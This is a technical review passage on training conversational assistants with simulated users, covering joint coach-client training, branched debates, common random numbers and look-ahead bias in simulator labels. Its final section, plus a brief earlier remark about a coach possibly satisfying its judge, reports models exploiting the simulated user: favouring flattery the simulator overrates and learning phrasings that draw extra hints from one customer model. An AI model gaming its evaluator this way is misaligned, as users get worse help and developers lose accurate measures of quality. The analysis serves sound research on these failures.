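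To see how the client changed, Long and colleagues ran each round's version with the same coach, which had only learned to imitate example dialogues. The judge classed 13.5% of the original client's turns as emotional, compared with 82.5% of the round-8 client's. The share of ambivalent turns fell from 80% to 14%. The marking scheme largely explains this shift, because a direct question about change can earn at most a 2 on the first quality when the client is emotional. Emotional turns are therefore an easy way to lower the coach's marks. Probably few real coaching sessions involve this much distress.

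Long and colleagues tried to keep the client plausible by using its original version as the fixed reference in every round of training. If the reference had been updated along with the client, small departures from the original could have accumulated over 13 rounds. But the original client was trained on dialogues in which GPT-4o-mini played the client, so the reference keeps it close to another simulated client.

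In the comparison mentioned earlier, Long and colleagues tested both coaches with the round-8 client. The coach scored 4.25 after joint training and 3.10 after one-sided training, in which the client didn't change. The two coaches were almost level after five rounds (3.01 and 2.97), and the lead was only 0.30 after eight. The round-8 client then generated the dialogues for round 9, and the lead grew to 1.15 over the next four rounds. Some of the late improvement may therefore reflect practice with the test client. Long and colleagues don't report how the coach from one-sided training did with any other client, so we don't know how much joint training would help with a wider population.

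They tested the jointly trained coach with three other clients, played by GPT-5.4-mini with prompts to be emotional, resistant or ambivalent. The strongest competitor was GPT-5.5 with the judge's marking scheme in its prompt. DACT's coach beat it by 0.92 points with the round-8 client, but by only 0.07 with the emotional client and 0.09 with the resistant one. With the ambivalent client, DACT's coach scored slightly lower.

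Across these three clients, the average lead was only about 0.03 points, so nearly all of the published overall lead of 0.25 comes from the client used in the coach's training. Matching GPT-5.5 is still a good result for a 32-billion-parameter model. DACT's coach also made far fewer of the errors the judge checks for, although the same judge had supplied the training labels. Unsolicited advice, for example, appeared in 0.33% of the coach's sentences and 12.54% of GPT-5.5's.

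### Agreement with a human expert

Long and colleagues asked one trained practitioner of motivational interviewing to rank the replies in 80 preference pairs without seeing the judge's choices. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 pairs, or 77.5%, with a 95% interval of about 67 to 85%. These were the pairs with the largest score differences in each of four rounds, so agreement on typical pairs is probably lower.

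The practitioner saw the judge's marking scheme and the conversation up to each reply, but none of the simulated continuations. The result therefore supports the judge's marks for individual replies more than it supports the averages over later turns.

Agreement was 90% in round 3, 80% in round 6, 65% in round 9 and 75% in round 12. Long and colleagues suggest that the coach's replies became harder to tell apart as they improved. Agreement would also fall if the coach were learning to satisfy the judge in ways an expert doesn't value. With only 20 pairs per round, the fall could even be due to chance.

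### Branched debates

An earlier study used a much smaller tree to train debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, another language model, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters gave two speeches each, speaking simultaneously.

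The researchers sampled two versions of one debater's first speech, then two second speeches after each version. This produced four transcripts and three preference pairs. They scored each speech by the judge's confidence in that debater's side, using the average of two transcripts for a first speech and a single transcript for a second speech.

The two transcripts used to evaluate a first speech also contain the same second speech from the opponent. In the notation above, this is a tree with $b=1$ and $c=2$. If the opponent's speech contributed a variance of 0.15 and the debater's own second speech 0.10, the average over the two transcripts would have a variance of 0.20, making them equivalent to only 1.25 independent transcripts.

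Arnesen and colleagues dealt with close results by softening the labels instead of running more transcripts. If the two speeches have average confidences $C$ and $C'$, the model's target probability for preferring the first is $\sigma(7(C-C'))$. A lead of 0.1 gives a target of 67% and a lead of 0.5 gives 97%, whereas ordinary DPO would label both as certain preferences. In a trial with one round of training, they compared this formula with two other kinds of soft label and with ordinary DPO. The models trained with the two alternatives beat the ordinary DPO model in 71% and 67% of debates, and both narrowly lost to the model trained with the formula. These results support using the size of score differences when each reply has only one or two continuations.

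The debater's opponent is also trained to make it lose, but this is appropriate because a debater will face such opponents in use, whereas a health coach's clients have no interest in making the coach fail. DACT's client only makes the coach's task harder, while the debater's opponent also gives the judge a rival case to weigh, which may have made the judge harder to mislead. When the researchers trained a model to persuade the judge with no opponent present, the correlation between its success with the training judge and its success with another judge was only 0.51, compared with 0.98 for the debaters.

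## Using the same simulated user and random draws in both branches

Using the same simulated user and random draws in both branches can make the estimated difference between the two replies' scores more precise. If an unusually helpful user raises both scores by the same amount, that amount cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. Sharing turns among continuations of the same reply, as in a dialogue tree, instead makes their average less precise.

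Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. Adewunmi and Aickelin (2013), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques*, explain that it puts the systems under comparison in similar conditions, so that any difference in results comes from the systems and not from chance. For two branches with scores $R_A$ and $R_B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_A-R_B)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_A,R_B)$$

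The covariance measures how much the two scores vary together, and it is zero for independent continuations. A positive covariance makes the estimated difference more precise without additional continuations. The average difference is still Δ, because the distribution of users in each branch is unchanged.

Suppose single scores have a variance of 0.25, and 0.15 of that comes from which user the developer drew. For instance, half of the users might succeed about 89% of the time and the other half about 11%. If each user affects both replies equally, the covariance is 0.15, and using the same user in both branches cuts the variance of the difference from 0.5 to 0.2. At a gap of 0.1, the number of continuations per branch needed for a 5% error rate falls from 136 to 55. At a gap of 0.3 with three continuations per branch, the error rate falls from 23% to 12%.

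*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a paper on training simulated robots and game-playing programs, applied the technique to branching. Its "vine" procedure runs an agent, returns to some of the states the agent reached, tries several actions from each, and continues every branch with the same sequence of random numbers. According to the paper, this can greatly reduce the variance of the differences between branches. Its robot experiments compared branching with ordinary sampling, so they don't isolate the effect of sharing random numbers. The idea is older, and the paper cites a discussion of it by Ng and Jordan from 2000.

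### What the branches can share

The hidden goal and the persona are the easiest things to share between branches. Some systems already do this, though not necessarily to reduce noise. In CollabLLM, the simulated user has the same goal for every candidate reply to a prefix, and each of Long and colleagues' trees has a single client persona.

Some simulators have no persona for the two branches to share. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) points out that UserLM-8b works from a task description and the conversation so far, and doesn't represent a particular individual. When Naous and colleagues ran ten conversations for each task, those with UserLM-8b as the user differed more from each other than those with GPT-4o. Giving both branches the same task therefore probably leaves more noise with UserLM-8b than with GPT-4o.

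Both branches should also use the same simulator model and settings, mainly to avoid bias. The same assistant can do much better with one simulator than with another, so using different simulators for the two replies could give one of them a large advantage. The temperature, length limit and rule for ending a conversation should match for the same reason. If the developer wants labels that don't depend on one simulator, it's better to draw a simulator at random for each repetition and use it in both branches.

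Even with the same user and simulator, the model chooses each word at random. A developer can also use the same random draws in both branches, but this works less well, for reasons explained below.

### Users who disagree about the replies

Sharing the user helps because the user's effect cancels, and it cancels only if it is similar in both branches. Let $\Delta_u$ be the gap between the replies for user $u$, and let $\sigma_{c,A}^2$ and $\sigma_{c,B}^2$ be the variances that remain once the user is fixed. With a shared user,

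$$\mathrm{Var}(R_A-R_B)=\sigma_{c,A}^2+\sigma_{c,B}^2+\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_u)$$

The last term is zero if every user has the same gap. It can be large if impatient users do better with a draft and careful users do better with a question. The average scores below are invented, and the two kinds of user are equally common.

| User | Draft | Question | Advantage of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
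| Careful | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the remaining variance is 0.10 for each continuation, the difference has a variance of 0.28 with separate users and 0.36 with shared ones. Sharing increases the variance here because a user who raises one continuation's score lowers the other's. The number of continuations needed for a 5% error rises from 76 to 98.

A developer who knows the mix of users can avoid this loss by including each kind in its proper proportion in both branches. Differences between kinds of user then add no noise, and about 55 continuations per branch are enough.

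Users still need to vary across repetitions when both branches share a user, and giving each prefix its own persona isn't enough. With enough continuations for each, half the labels would favour the draft and half the question, so DPO would learn to treat the two as equally good, at least if nothing in the prefix shows which kind of user is present. REFUEL's regression would still give the right answer, because the average of −0.3 and 0.5 is 0.1.

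The better design draws a new user for each repetition and runs both branches once with that user. For a fixed number of continuations, this gives the most precise estimate of the average gap, for the same reason that using each prefix only once does.

The new users do have to fit the prefix. Someone who has already written three paragraphs of careful instructions is unlikely to be a person who can't be bothered to type, so drawing personas from the whole population would measure the reply's value for the wrong people. If a simulator wrote the prefix, its original persona fits automatically, but the developer has to check any others. (A goal taken from a recorded conversation can also give away how that conversation went.)

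### Sharing the draws behind each word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token $t$ a probability $p_t$, and a sampler picks one. The Gumbel-max trick does this by drawing a random number $G_t$ for each token and choosing

$$\arg\max_t\left(\ln p_t+G_t\right),\qquad G_t=-\ln(-\ln v_t)$$

where each $v_t$ is a separate random number, uniform between 0 and 1. This picks every token with exactly the probability $p_t$. To couple two branches, the developer uses the same values of $G_t$ in both.

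Suppose a simulated user's next word is either "Sure" or "No". In branch A the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and in branch B they are 50% each. With independent draws, the user's answers in the two branches differ half the time. With shared draws, they differ only 10% of the time, which is the lowest rate possible with these probabilities.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare different models' answers to the same prompts. With two small Llama models on computer science questions, coupling the random draws gave the same accuracy with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, and disappeared for very different ones. The method adds no computation. PyTorch's standard sampler already uses the Gumbel-max trick, so running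 both models from the same random seed can be enough to couple them.

Sharing random draws helps less in branched conversations. The same model plays the user in both branches, but it has to answer different messages. If the assistant sends a draft in one branch and asks a question in the other, the user might ask for references in the first and describe the readers in the second. The model's word probabilities can therefore differ from the first word of the reply. Once the replies diverge, the fifth word of one has no particular connection to the fifth word of the other, so sharing the draws for those words has little effect.

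Equal seeds can also fail if the assistant and the simulated user draw from the same sequence of random numbers. A seed fixes that sequence, and a program normally uses the numbers in order. A 600-token draft therefore uses up 600 steps of the sequence before the user replies, while a 20-token question uses only 20. The simulated user then gets different random numbers in the two branches, even where the choices are alike.

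*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this failure in epidemic simulations. In its example, each infected person needs an extra random number for the incubation time. If a vaccine prevents the infection, the program skips that draw, and the next person in the list gets a different random number even though the vaccine has nothing to do with them. The misalignment can even make the covariance negative, so that equal seeds increase the variance.

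Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2". The number then stays the same whatever happened earlier. In a conversation, the label could be "second user turn, fifth token", which would restart the alignment at each turn, but the fifth tokens of two unrelated sentences still wouldn't correspond. Buffalo and colleagues stress that someone has to decide which events count as the same, and that a program can't do this automatically.

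For conversations, it probably makes more sense to share random draws for larger events than for individual tokens. Before either branch starts, a developer could randomly draw how many questions the user will tolerate and whether the user will mention the school newspaper without being asked, then give the simulator the same resulting instructions in both branches. This amounts to a more detailed persona, and it works with any model that accepts a prompt.

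### Sharing can change which reply wins

Sharing random events never changes the average difference between two replies, but it can change how often each reply wins, and therefore the labels that DPO learns from.

With pass/fail scores, sharing the user and random draws mostly helps. In the earlier example, reply A succeeded 60% of the time and reply B 50%, and 40% of the labels from independent continuations were wrong. Under the closest possible coupling, B never succeeds when A fails, so all the labels are correct, but only 10% of pairs produce one, instead of half. The labels also no longer reflect the size of the gap, because even a slightly better reply never loses.

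With graded scores, sharing can make single comparisons worse. In the REFUEL section's example, the better reply, B, usually loses slightly but sometimes wins by a lot. Suppose each user also raises or lowers both scores by a normally distributed amount with variance 0.15.

| Continuations per branch | Wrong labels, separate users | Wrong labels, shared user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 60% |
| 3 | 42% | 22% |

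Separate users add noise that often reverses B's narrow defeats but less often its large wins, which happens to bring the labels closer to the right answer. Sharing the user removes that noise. With three continuations, the averages are more reliable and sharing becomes clearly better. A developer who uses hard labels from skewed scores should therefore average several continuations as well as sharing the user.

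Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example of the same effect with three models whose average success rates on two kinds of prompt are 70%, 69.5% and 69%. Under independent generation, the model with the highest success rate has the lowest win rate, while under coupling the win rates rank the models correctly. The reversal depends on ignoring losses. Subtracting losses from wins gives the correct ranking under both methods.

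Coupled and independent generation also produced different rankings in practice, when GPT-4o compared six Llama models' answers to 500 questions that people had asked chatbots. An 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place under independent generation, but the original alone ranked first under coupled generation.

### Measured savings

*Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) goes further by reusing whole outcomes. When two systems under test make the same decision in the same situation, the experiment collects one result and counts it for both. The method arranges the random choices so that the systems agree as often as possible while each still behaves exactly as it would alone. If two assistants agree in 80 of 100 cases, the experiment needs 120 results instead of 200, and the 80 shared results add no noise to the comparison.

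In a test with 12 language models, the method used about 80% of the results that separate runs would have needed. Its median squared error was 59 to 67% lower than that of separate runs on the same reduced budget. But the method saves little when the systems rarely agree, and the two replies in a branched pair differ by design. It also assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next situation, which is clearly false in a conversation. It would be more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant that often give the same reply.

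In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to compare a model with later versions of itself. When a later version produced the same answer as the original, they didn't pay a judge to score it, because the two scores would cancel. Together with coupled sampling, this cost 46 to 51% less than independent sampling for about the same precision. Each test involved a single answer and no simulated user.

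The closest measurement for branches comes from a computer game. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) made seven copies of a survival game at chosen moments and had the same agent continue each copy for 20 steps. When each copy had its own random events, the best copy scored 0.455 points above the average of the seven. When all seven had the same random events, the best copy's lead fell by 69%, to 0.142.

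That figure probably overstates what a developer could save with branched conversations. At 85% of the decisions, all seven copies began with the same action, so luck accounted for most of the differences between them. The best copy's lead is also a different quantity from the variance of a difference. But the experiment shows how easily a branch can win through luck. Admoni and colleagues wanted to keep the luckiest continuation because their agent could carry on from it, while a developer who labels replies wants to remove that luck.

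No published study appears to have measured the saving for branched conversations with simulated users. *SimInter* (2026) has a similar design, but it compares simulators rather than replies. It tests three ways of simulating people who want film recommendations, using the same 100 users for each, and analyses the differences user by user.

Using the same random draws does not always reduce variance. Adewunmi and Aickelin tested this technique, known as common random numbers, and two others on models of a factory, a call centre and a distribution centre. Common random numbers did not reduce the variance in all three. They also repeat a textbook warning that the only way to find out whether the technique helped is to run the simulation again without it.

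For branched pairs, this warning seems too pessimistic. Sharing the user doesn't change the variance of either branch's own scores, so a developer can estimate both variances and the covariance from the paired scores, then calculate how noisy the difference between branches would have been with separate users. Three pairs at one prefix are too few for a good estimate, but the developer can average the estimates over thousands of prefixes. Anyone who already runs several continuations per branch could measure the reduction in noise without generating more, as long as each repetition used a new user shared by both branches.

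## Simulated users told how the original conversation went

A developer who branches recorded conversations has to tell the simulated user what it wants. Because the recording seems to show this, many developers ask a language model to read the whole conversation and write a label for the user, such as a summary of the user's intent, a personality or an outcome like "ended frustrated". The simulator gets this label in both branches. But the recorded conversation followed one particular reply, so the label can include information about what happened after that reply.

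Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, analyse this problem for developers who test new assistants on simulated users, and call it look-ahead bias. For branched pairs, the argument runs as follows:

1. The label depends partly on the original assistant's later turns. A user may have ended frustrated because the assistant kept giving unhelpful answers, and then the label describes the assistant as much as the user.
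2. A simulator trained on labelled conversations learns which messages go with which label. If its prompt contains "ended frustrated", it favours the messages that usually preceded a frustrated ending.
3. The strength of this effect depends on the reply the user has just read and on what the original assistant tended to do next. It can therefore hurt one branch more than the other.

If $h$ is the conversation so far, $u$ the user's next message and $z$ the label, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that a perfectly trained simulator would use:

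$$P_{\text{sim}}(u\mid h,z)=P(u\mid h)\cdot\frac{P_{\text{old}}(z\mid h,u)}{P_{\text{old}}(z\mid h)}$$

The first factor describes what real users do. The fraction, called the tilt, measures how much more likely the label becomes after the user sends $u$ in conversations with the original assistant.

### A frustrated user after a good reply and a bad one

Suppose a developer compares a good reply with a bad one, and the original assistant gave the good reply in some conversations and the bad one in others. The first three rows of the table below are invented, and the last row follows from them.

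| | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who complain in their next message | 20% | 50% |
| Complaining users who end frustrated | 80% | 80% |
| Other users who end frustrated | 2% | 50% |
| Frustrated users who complained in that message | 91% | 62% |

After the bad reply, half of the users who didn't complain still ended the conversation frustrated, because the original assistant kept answering badly. A "frustrated" label is therefore little help in predicting a user's next message. After the good reply, almost nobody ended frustrated without complaining first, so the same label makes a complaint nearly certain.

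A simulator with this label would complain more often after the good reply than after the bad one. If the judge scores conversations 1 without a complaint and 0 with one, the good reply averages 0.8 and the bad one 0.5 with real users, but 0.09 and 0.38 with simulated users. With one continuation per branch, the bad reply would win in 86% of the pairs that aren't tied. Using the same label in both branches doesn't cancel the bias, because the bias depends on the reply.

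Part of the label may still be useful. People who end frustrated are probably less patient than average, and a simulator continuing their conversation should have that information. But whether a user "ended frustrated" depends on both the user's patience and the original assistant's mistakes.

### The density ratio

Tennenholtz and colleagues measure the bias by dividing the probability of a conversation with simulated users by its probability with real ones. For a conversation $\tau$ of $T$ turns, in which the assistant replies $a_t$ at turn $t$, this ratio is

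$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P(\tau)}=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_{\text{old}}(z\mid h_{t-1},u_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(z\mid h_{t-1},u_t,a_t)}\right]$$

where the average is over the labels an annotator might give to $\tau$. Each factor compares how likely the label was just before the assistant's reply with how likely it was just after. If the replies made the label more likely, the ratio is below 1 and the simulator produces such conversations too rarely.

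In the paper's example, a shop assistant recommends one of two items. Real users buy item 1 80% of the time when it is recommended, and item 0 20% of the time. The original assistant recommended them equally often, so half of the recorded conversations are labeled "purchase". A new assistant that always recommends item 1 should sell it 80% of the time. But half of the simulated users are told that they will buy something and the other half that they won't, so the simulated rate stays at 50%. Successful conversations about item 1 therefore occur 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as often as they should, and unsuccessful ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as often.

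If both branches of a pair have the same label, they always end in a tie, even though the true gap between the two recommendations is 0.6. A routine check might not detect this, because simulated users talking to the original assistant would still buy something in 50% of conversations, as real users did, even though their choice no longer depended on the recommendation.

### The variance theorem

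A label also means something different with each assistant. Someone who ended frustrated with a very good assistant was probably hard to please, while almost anyone might end frustrated with a poor one. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that a user with label $z$ would send message $u_t$ in conversations with the new assistant, divided by the probability that the simulator sends it. Multiplying these ratios over a conversation gives $W=\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T$. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the variance of $\rho_t$ is at least $\eta$ at every turn, then

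$$\mathrm{Var}(W)\ge(1+\eta)^T-1$$

At $\eta=0.1$ and $T=10$, the bound is about 1.6.

The weight $W$ is the factor by which a developer would have to count each simulated conversation up or down for its user messages to represent the right users. Its average is 1, and if its variance is zero, no correction is needed. By a common rule of thumb, at a variance of 1.6, 1,000 reweighted conversations carry about as much information as 385 ordinary ones.

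The paper's abstract describes this as an explosion in the variance of evaluation metrics, which is misleading for preference training. A developer who labels pairs averages the simulated scores without weights, and the theorem doesn't imply that those scores get noisier. The variance of $W$ limits their bias, because the error in a reply's average score can't exceed the standard deviation of $W$ times the standard deviation of the score. With a variance of 1.6 and a pass/fail score that averages 0.5, the limit is 0.63, which is too high to rule out any possible error. Only the turns simulated after the branch count towards $T$, so for a continuation of two turns the theorem's lower bound on the variance is 0.21.

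Making the simulator more fluent doesn't fix this, because $\rho_t$ compares two assistants, not two styles of writing. In another of the paper's examples, users make request A or request B equally often. The original assistant succeeded with A 100% of the time and with B 50%, so two thirds of its successful users had asked for A. A stricter assistant succeeds with A 50% of the time and with B 10%, so five sixths of its successful users will have asked for A. A simulator that copies the recordings perfectly still asks for A two thirds of the time when its label is "success". This mismatch gives $\rho_1$ a variance of 0.125.

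Tennenholtz and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that any new assistant guarantees a positive $\eta$. If the new assistant had halved both original success rates, to 50% and 25%, two thirds of its successful users would still have asked for A, and $\rho_1$ would be 1. The geometric growth requires a mismatch at every turn, which is plausible but not certain when two assistants behave very differently.

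### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use only facts fixed before the conversation, such as the user's age, occupation or opening request. The assistant's replies can't affect them, so every factor in the density ratio is 1. However, the developer gives up control over the outcome, and recorded conversations often lack such facts. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the idea with a "cognitive profile" of traits such as expertise and tone, but they had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer it from the whole conversation. Their prompt also asked for directions on how the user handles errors. Those reactions are easier to see when the assistant makes many errors, so these profiles probably also reveal something about how the conversation went.

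A developer can also track the user's state turn by turn. An annotator reads each recorded conversation only up to the current user message and notes the user's emotion, mental load and intention. The simulator learns to write this state before each message. This method requires an annotation for every turn, and the developer can't choose where the conversation will go. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) similarly distinguishes classifying the intent of an existing message from predicting the next intent. A new branch needs predicted intents, because the recorded ones belong to messages that answered the original reply.

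To regain some control, Tennenholtz and colleagues give the simulator a starting mood and a rule for how that mood changes, such as losing patience quickly when the assistant misunderstands. They tested this against the label "ends frustrated" on four shopping assistants. Between 8 and 13% of real users became frustrated, depending on the assistant. With the label, 75 to 78% of simulated users did, almost regardless of the assistant. With the low-patience rule, the share ranged from 9.8% with a sympathetic assistant to 38.6% with a dry, technical one. Frustration under the rule therefore depends on how the assistant behaves, but without data on impatient people, nobody can tell whether 38.6% is realistic. A developer who wants a particular kind of conversation must also search for a mood and a rule that produce it.

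The remaining remedy keeps the label and also gives the simulator the new assistant's system prompt, so that the simulator can learn what the label means with different assistants. This requires recordings from many assistants and relies on the simulator to generalize to a new one. It also works poorly for preference training, which changes the assistant's weights each round but not its system prompt. For assistants with hidden prompts, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest using a short description of observed behaviour, which a developer could rewrite after each round.

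### Results on WildChat and ConvApparel-V2

Tennenholtz and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 models as simulators on WildChat, a collection of recorded chatbot conversations, and compared the simulators with the human users in those conversations. A "scenario" label summarizes how the whole interaction went.

| User | Turns per conversation | Refines the request gradually | Writes highly detailed requests | Task left unresolved |
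|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | 48.4% | 11.5% | 85.4% |
| Simulator without a label | 3.55 | 32.3% | 11.3% | 91.1% |
| Scenario label | 7.37 | 28.7% | 24.5% | 83.2% |
| Cognitive profile | 5.19 | 29.1% | 14.1% | 83.8% |
| Turn-by-turn state | 4.78 | 30.2% | 21.1% | 76.8% |

The scenario label made conversations much longer and doubled the share with highly detailed requests. This fits the theory, since a simulator that knows everything the user eventually asked for may ask for it all at once. Tracking the state turn by turn brought the length close to that of real conversations. Tennenholtz and colleagues say this method "resolves these distortions", but highly detailed requests remained almost as common, and the method's share of unresolved tasks was the furthest from the human figure. Hindsight also can't explain most of the missing refinement, because the simulator with no label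 refined its requests in only 32.3% of conversations.

The other dataset, *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), was built to test whether simulators adapt to assistants that are new to them. People shopped for clothes with either a good or a bad recommender. ConvApparel-V2 adds ten assistants with distinct styles. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants for footwear and tested them on four others, including a very terse "Efficient Matchmaker". The first two columns of figures below are for that assistant, and the last covers all four.

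| User | Words per turn | Conversations with negative sentiment | Variance of $W$ after five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9% | – |
| Label from the whole conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% | 5.14 |
| The same, with the assistant's prompt | 13.2 | 16.4% | 0.94 |
| Turn-by-turn state | 14.1 | 18.2% | 0.14 |
| The same, with the assistant's prompt | 11.8 | 12.2% | 0.05 |

To estimate $W$, the researchers trained two classifiers to predict the label from an unfinished conversation, one on conversations with the training assistants and the other on conversations with the test assistants. For the standard simulator, the variance rose from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five. An open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, reached 3.81. This growth is evidence for the theorem, but the low figures for turn-by-turn states are less informative, because the researchers calculated $W$ for those simulators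 relative to the states rather than the whole-conversation label, which in theory makes it 1 by construction. The comparison with people is better evidence for this remedy, and combining it with the assistant's prompt did very well in that comparison.

### Goals that training pipelines use

A simulated user whose goal comes from the task cannot learn from that goal how an earlier assistant performed. CollabLLM's finished articles exist before the simulated conversation starts, as do the reference answers, program specifications and author's notes that *Collaborative Theory of Mind* gives its simulated users.

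Summarizing the user's goals from a finished conversation is riskier, because a question the user asked only because of the original answer can be mistaken for a goal they had from the start. *Learning to Clarify* (2024), which trains assistants to ask clarifying questions, uses such summaries. A language model summarizes what the user wanted to know, then replies to the new assistant as the user, with that summary in its prompt.

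Leaving out the assistant's turns doesn't fully solve this. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) extracts goals from the user's messages alone, but one example in its prompt includes the message "So does it mean determinism is refuted?", which clearly responds to something the assistant said. The prompt also asks for goals specific enough to reproduce a similar conversation. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) goes further by repeatedly revising a description of the user after comparing simulated conversations with the recorded one. This should make the simulator follow the recording more closely, but a branch with a different reply needs to depart from it.

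A vague summary of the user's goal reveals less about how the original conversation went. "Wants an essay on climate change" would probably be the summary whatever the assistant had replied. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o read the full conversation and write the user's goal in one line, leaving out specific details. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* likewise uses high-level intents summarized from WildChat.

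But a summary can also mislead by omission. In the essay example, suppose the original assistant immediately wrote a draft and the user left without mentioning the school newspaper. The summary can't include the readers' age, so when the assistant in the other branch asks who will read the essay, the simulated user has to invent an answer or avoid answering. Recorded conversations with an assistant that rarely asks questions may therefore make questions look less useful than they are.

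A developer can avoid both problems by summarizing only the shared prefix. When the prefix is short, the simulator may have too little information, but any details it invents won't come from the original assistant's later turns. The developer could also write each goal twice, once from the prefix and once from the whole conversation, and count how many preference labels change.

### When the simulator infers a different user in each branch

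Even a persona fixed in advance doesn't guarantee the same user in both branches. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, point out that a language model fills in the persona's unstated details from everything it has read, including the assistant's messages. A model told only to be a 30-year-old man may play a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical language and a less active man when the coach speaks generally. If the conversation with one coach then goes better, the reason may be that the simulated client was easier to coach.

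To detect this, Lin and colleagues had simulated users discuss a book or film with an assistant prompted to be positive or negative about it, then asked them about things an assistant can't change, such as their race or citizenship. For many models, the distribution of answers differed between the two conditions. With 30 runs per condition, chance alone would make the shares of "yes" answers to an evenly split question differ by about 0.10 on average. But the measured effect of the assistant also shifted as the researchers specified more of the persona, which suggests that the simulated people had differed between conditions.

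They correct for this by asking the simulated user for a missing detail in both conditions, picking one of the two answers at random, and adding it to the persona in both. Questions closely related to the topic usually reduced the mismatch, while general facts such as income or marital status sometimes made it worse. In the essay example, a developer could specify in advance how much the simulated user knows about climate change, so that the user doesn't become an expert just because the draft is technical.

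The assistant's style can also affect how well the simulator performs. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulator completed 62.8% of workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, which gave the simulator a record of what it had already tried. Once the simulator kept its own record, the assistant's style made little difference. If the simulator keeps no such record, a reply that repeats details could win in a branched pair because it helps the simulator keep track, even if a person would have remembered without it.

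## Training runs in which the model exploited its simulated user

More continuations can't correct a bias in the simulated user. In the essay example, they made the wrong label more certain, and the same happens if simulated users respond too well to flattery.

Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.7 on average with simulated users and 0.5 with people, while a plain reply averages 0.6 with both. The plain reply is then 0.1 better with people and 0.1 worse with simulated users. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the labels are as follows.

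| Continuations per branch | Labels that wrongly favour the flattering reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 78% |
| 136 | 95% |

The best-fitting DPO margin in favour of flattery rises from 0.23 with one continuation per branch to 1.27 with 30. REFUEL's regression would also favour the flattering reply, converging to an advantage of 0.1.

Ordinary bias in a simulated user becomes simulator exploitation when training shifts the model towards whatever the simulator overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this can happen even if the scores are accurate on average, because optimization concentrates on the replies whose scores are too high. Suppose all replies are equally good for people, and the simulator's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-scoring of four replies is then overrated by 0.10 on average, and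 the best-scoring of 100 by 0.25. A model that tries more kinds of reply will find larger errors, and these errors recur in every continuation.

### LOGIGEN: the same customer at two temperatures

In *LOGIGEN* (2026), Zeng, Lu and colleagues trained agents to handle requests, such as booking a business trip, by updating a database under a company's rules. A program checks the final database against the correct one, so no language model judges the result. The simulated customer only gives instructions and answers the agent's questions.

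In one experiment, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on a subset of their tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both runs, at a temperature of 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. They tested both agents at intervals on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench with retail, airline and telecom tasks. The customer in these tests was either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

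| Measure | Trained with the customer at 0.1 | Trained with the customer at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | rose faster and stayed higher | rose more slowly and stayed lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | high and stable | stable |
| Test with GPT-4.1 | rose, then fell; on retail tasks it peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply | stable or improving, and eventually better than the other agent |

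The paper plots these results as curves without stating the scores, so the size of the drop is unclear.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the low-temperature agent overfitted. In their account, it learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek, and this weakened its general ability. The falling score with GPT-4.1 is good evidence for at least part of this. The agent had no practice with GPT-4.1 either before step 600 or after it, so a lack of practice can't explain why it got worse. It still did well with DeepSeek, so training hadn't simply broken it. A program checked the database, so the agent can't have gained by impressing a judge.

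The higher training reward is weaker evidence, although Zeng and colleagues also treat it as a sign of exploitation. A simulated customer at temperature 0.1 probably follows its instructions more consistently, which would make the tasks easier even for an agent that had not learned to exploit it. *EAU* (2026), which describes another system for training agents, notes that simulated users sometimes reveal what they should hide or invent answers that the task doesn't support. If these errors are more common at high temperature, some tasks may become impossible to complete.

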